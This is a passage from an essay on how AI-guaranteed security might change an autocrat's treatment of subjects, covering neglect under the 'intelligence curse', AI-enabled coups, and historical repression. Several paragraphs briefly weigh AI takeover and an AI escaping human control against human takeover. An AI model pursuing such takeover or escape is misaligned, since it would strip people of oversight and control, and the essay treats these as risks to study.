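The middle row is a warning about partial security. Repression is often cheaper than concessions, as deMeritt found, so a ruler whom AI had made somewhat safer might keep his police and stop paying for hospitals. Eibl and Hertog give a reason to expect the opposite where a welfare state already exists, since people who lose benefits have a reason to organise. Once A reached 100, their organising would no longer matter. He would not need repression, but he would not need anyone's loyalty either. (The zero for repression flatters him, because part of A would consist of cameras and armed drones.)

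The ruler could then simply neglect people. The best-known argument that powerful organisations would do so is Drago's *The Intelligence Curse*, which builds on an essay by Rudolf Laine. Drago thinks states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power, through votes or revolts. AI that outperformed humans at most work would remove the first reason. Governments would live on the income from AI, much as rentier states live on oil. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer profited from educated workers would have no incentive to fund schools. Oil states at least have to plan for the oil running out or losing its value, whereas AI would keep improving.

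AI-guaranteed security would also remove the second reason. Oman's sultans built and kept their welfare state because they feared unrest, and a ruler who could not be overthrown would be closer to the position of Equatorial Guinea's president. For this reason, Drago does not regard Oman as a solution. He and Laine have since argued that a regime that buys off a revolt can always return to repression, and that AI would let it anticipate most revolts.

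One critic of the intelligence curse doubts the standard account of oil states, because Norway and the Congo, the usual examples of success and failure, differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Economists' findings on oil and democracy are hard to combine because researchers measure both in different ways. The same critic thinks AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, which would make unemployment a minor worry. Another critic thinks economic incentives work slowly, and that an AI-assisted coup or a flood of propaganda would take power from ordinary people sooner. Drago and Laine reply that coups become easier when a country no longer needs its people's labour.

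The argument also applies less well to a single unchallenged ruler than to competing governments. A government competing with its neighbours has fewer resources left to compete with for every school it builds. A ruler who owned an automated world economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of it, and would need to care about them only slightly to do so. Complete neglect is therefore less likely under one secure ruler than under several insecure ones. It is easier to imagine partial neglect, in which the ruler feeds and houses people but moves them whenever he wants their land.

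Neglect differs from repression because it doesn't involve coercing opponents. But it could lead to repression if hungry people marched on the data centres and the regime used drones to disperse them.

### How bad would rule by a few be?

Davidson and Hadshar, who have written together on AI-enabled coups, both accept part of the optimist's case. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson writes that even people with bad characters often mistreat others for practical reasons, and that a world leader with material abundance would have fewer such reasons. Hadshar's profile grants that a leader guaranteed to stay in power would have no rational incentive to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

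They are gloomier than the optimist mainly because of the kind of person they expect to seize power. Davidson expects someone willing to seize power over everyone to be more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy. Such a person might enjoy cruelty or want revenge. He thinks AI systems would be less likely to have those motives, since trainers reward them for kindness and try not to reward selfishness. In this rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. When he spoke to AXRP later that year, however, he ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover. The two judgements are compatible if he thinks AI takeover is more likely.

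Hadshar also worries about selection, and equally about corruption. Even a well-meaning ruler would be tempted to break his promises whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and he would face no consequences if he did. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of a small group with unchecked power. The example is weak evidence about secure rulers, because the Khmer Rouge were purging their own ranks for supposed traitors and lost a war with Vietnam within four years of taking power.

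Hadshar's point about moral reflection applies better to a ruler who is truly safe. If power stays divided, some people will question accepted ideas and may persuade others. A single ruler might impose the beliefs he already holds, as if the Romans had made their views on slavery permanent. She allows that he might instead care about finding out what is right. There could then be more reflection than usual, though it would draw on a narrow range of experience. She describes the specific arguments about harm as "more brittle" than the common-sense objection to giving a handful of people control of the future.

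The optimist accepts that bad people are more likely to win power, and the estimate of 1 to 10 per cent is meant to allow for this. The three writers disagree more about how often a decent person would end up secure in power than about what security would do to that person, and none of them has data on how often it would happen. History offers little help, because past autocrats had to attract followers and survive rivals, and AI might let someone take power without being good at either.

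### Rulers who want more than safety

A ruler who wants only to be safe is the easiest case. Once AI had made him safe, he would have no reason to hurt his subjects, though no particular reason to help them either. He might relax repression simply because he had lost interest in them, and they might still consider themselves much better off than people were under Stalin.

Security could make a ruler more dangerous if he has a project for society. During China's birth campaign of 1983, villagers could at least hide a pregnancy, and local officials could look away. Secret disobedience has also helped to correct bad policies, as when the farmers of Xiaogang divided their collective fields. Such disobedience would have been impossible under a ruler whose AI monitored everything and obeyed him completely. The debate's pessimist mentions conversion therapy for gay people and the creation of a "New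 Soviet Man" as projects that such a ruler might impose on everyone. The ruler might also have a good project, such as ending disease, which security would help him finish.

The optimist doubts that anyone could keep up a grudge for centuries, and the cases give this some support. Franco eventually ended liability for wartime acts, and Kádár claimed to have called for an end to the executions once the score was even. But by the time revenge ended in Spain, many of its targets were dead, in exile or out of prison with their lives ruined. AI could find a ruler's enemies much faster than Franco's courts did, including people who had only insulted him in a private message. The optimist admits that the years just after a takeover could be rough, and a ruler with a grudge could do most of his killing then, long before he had time to become a better person.
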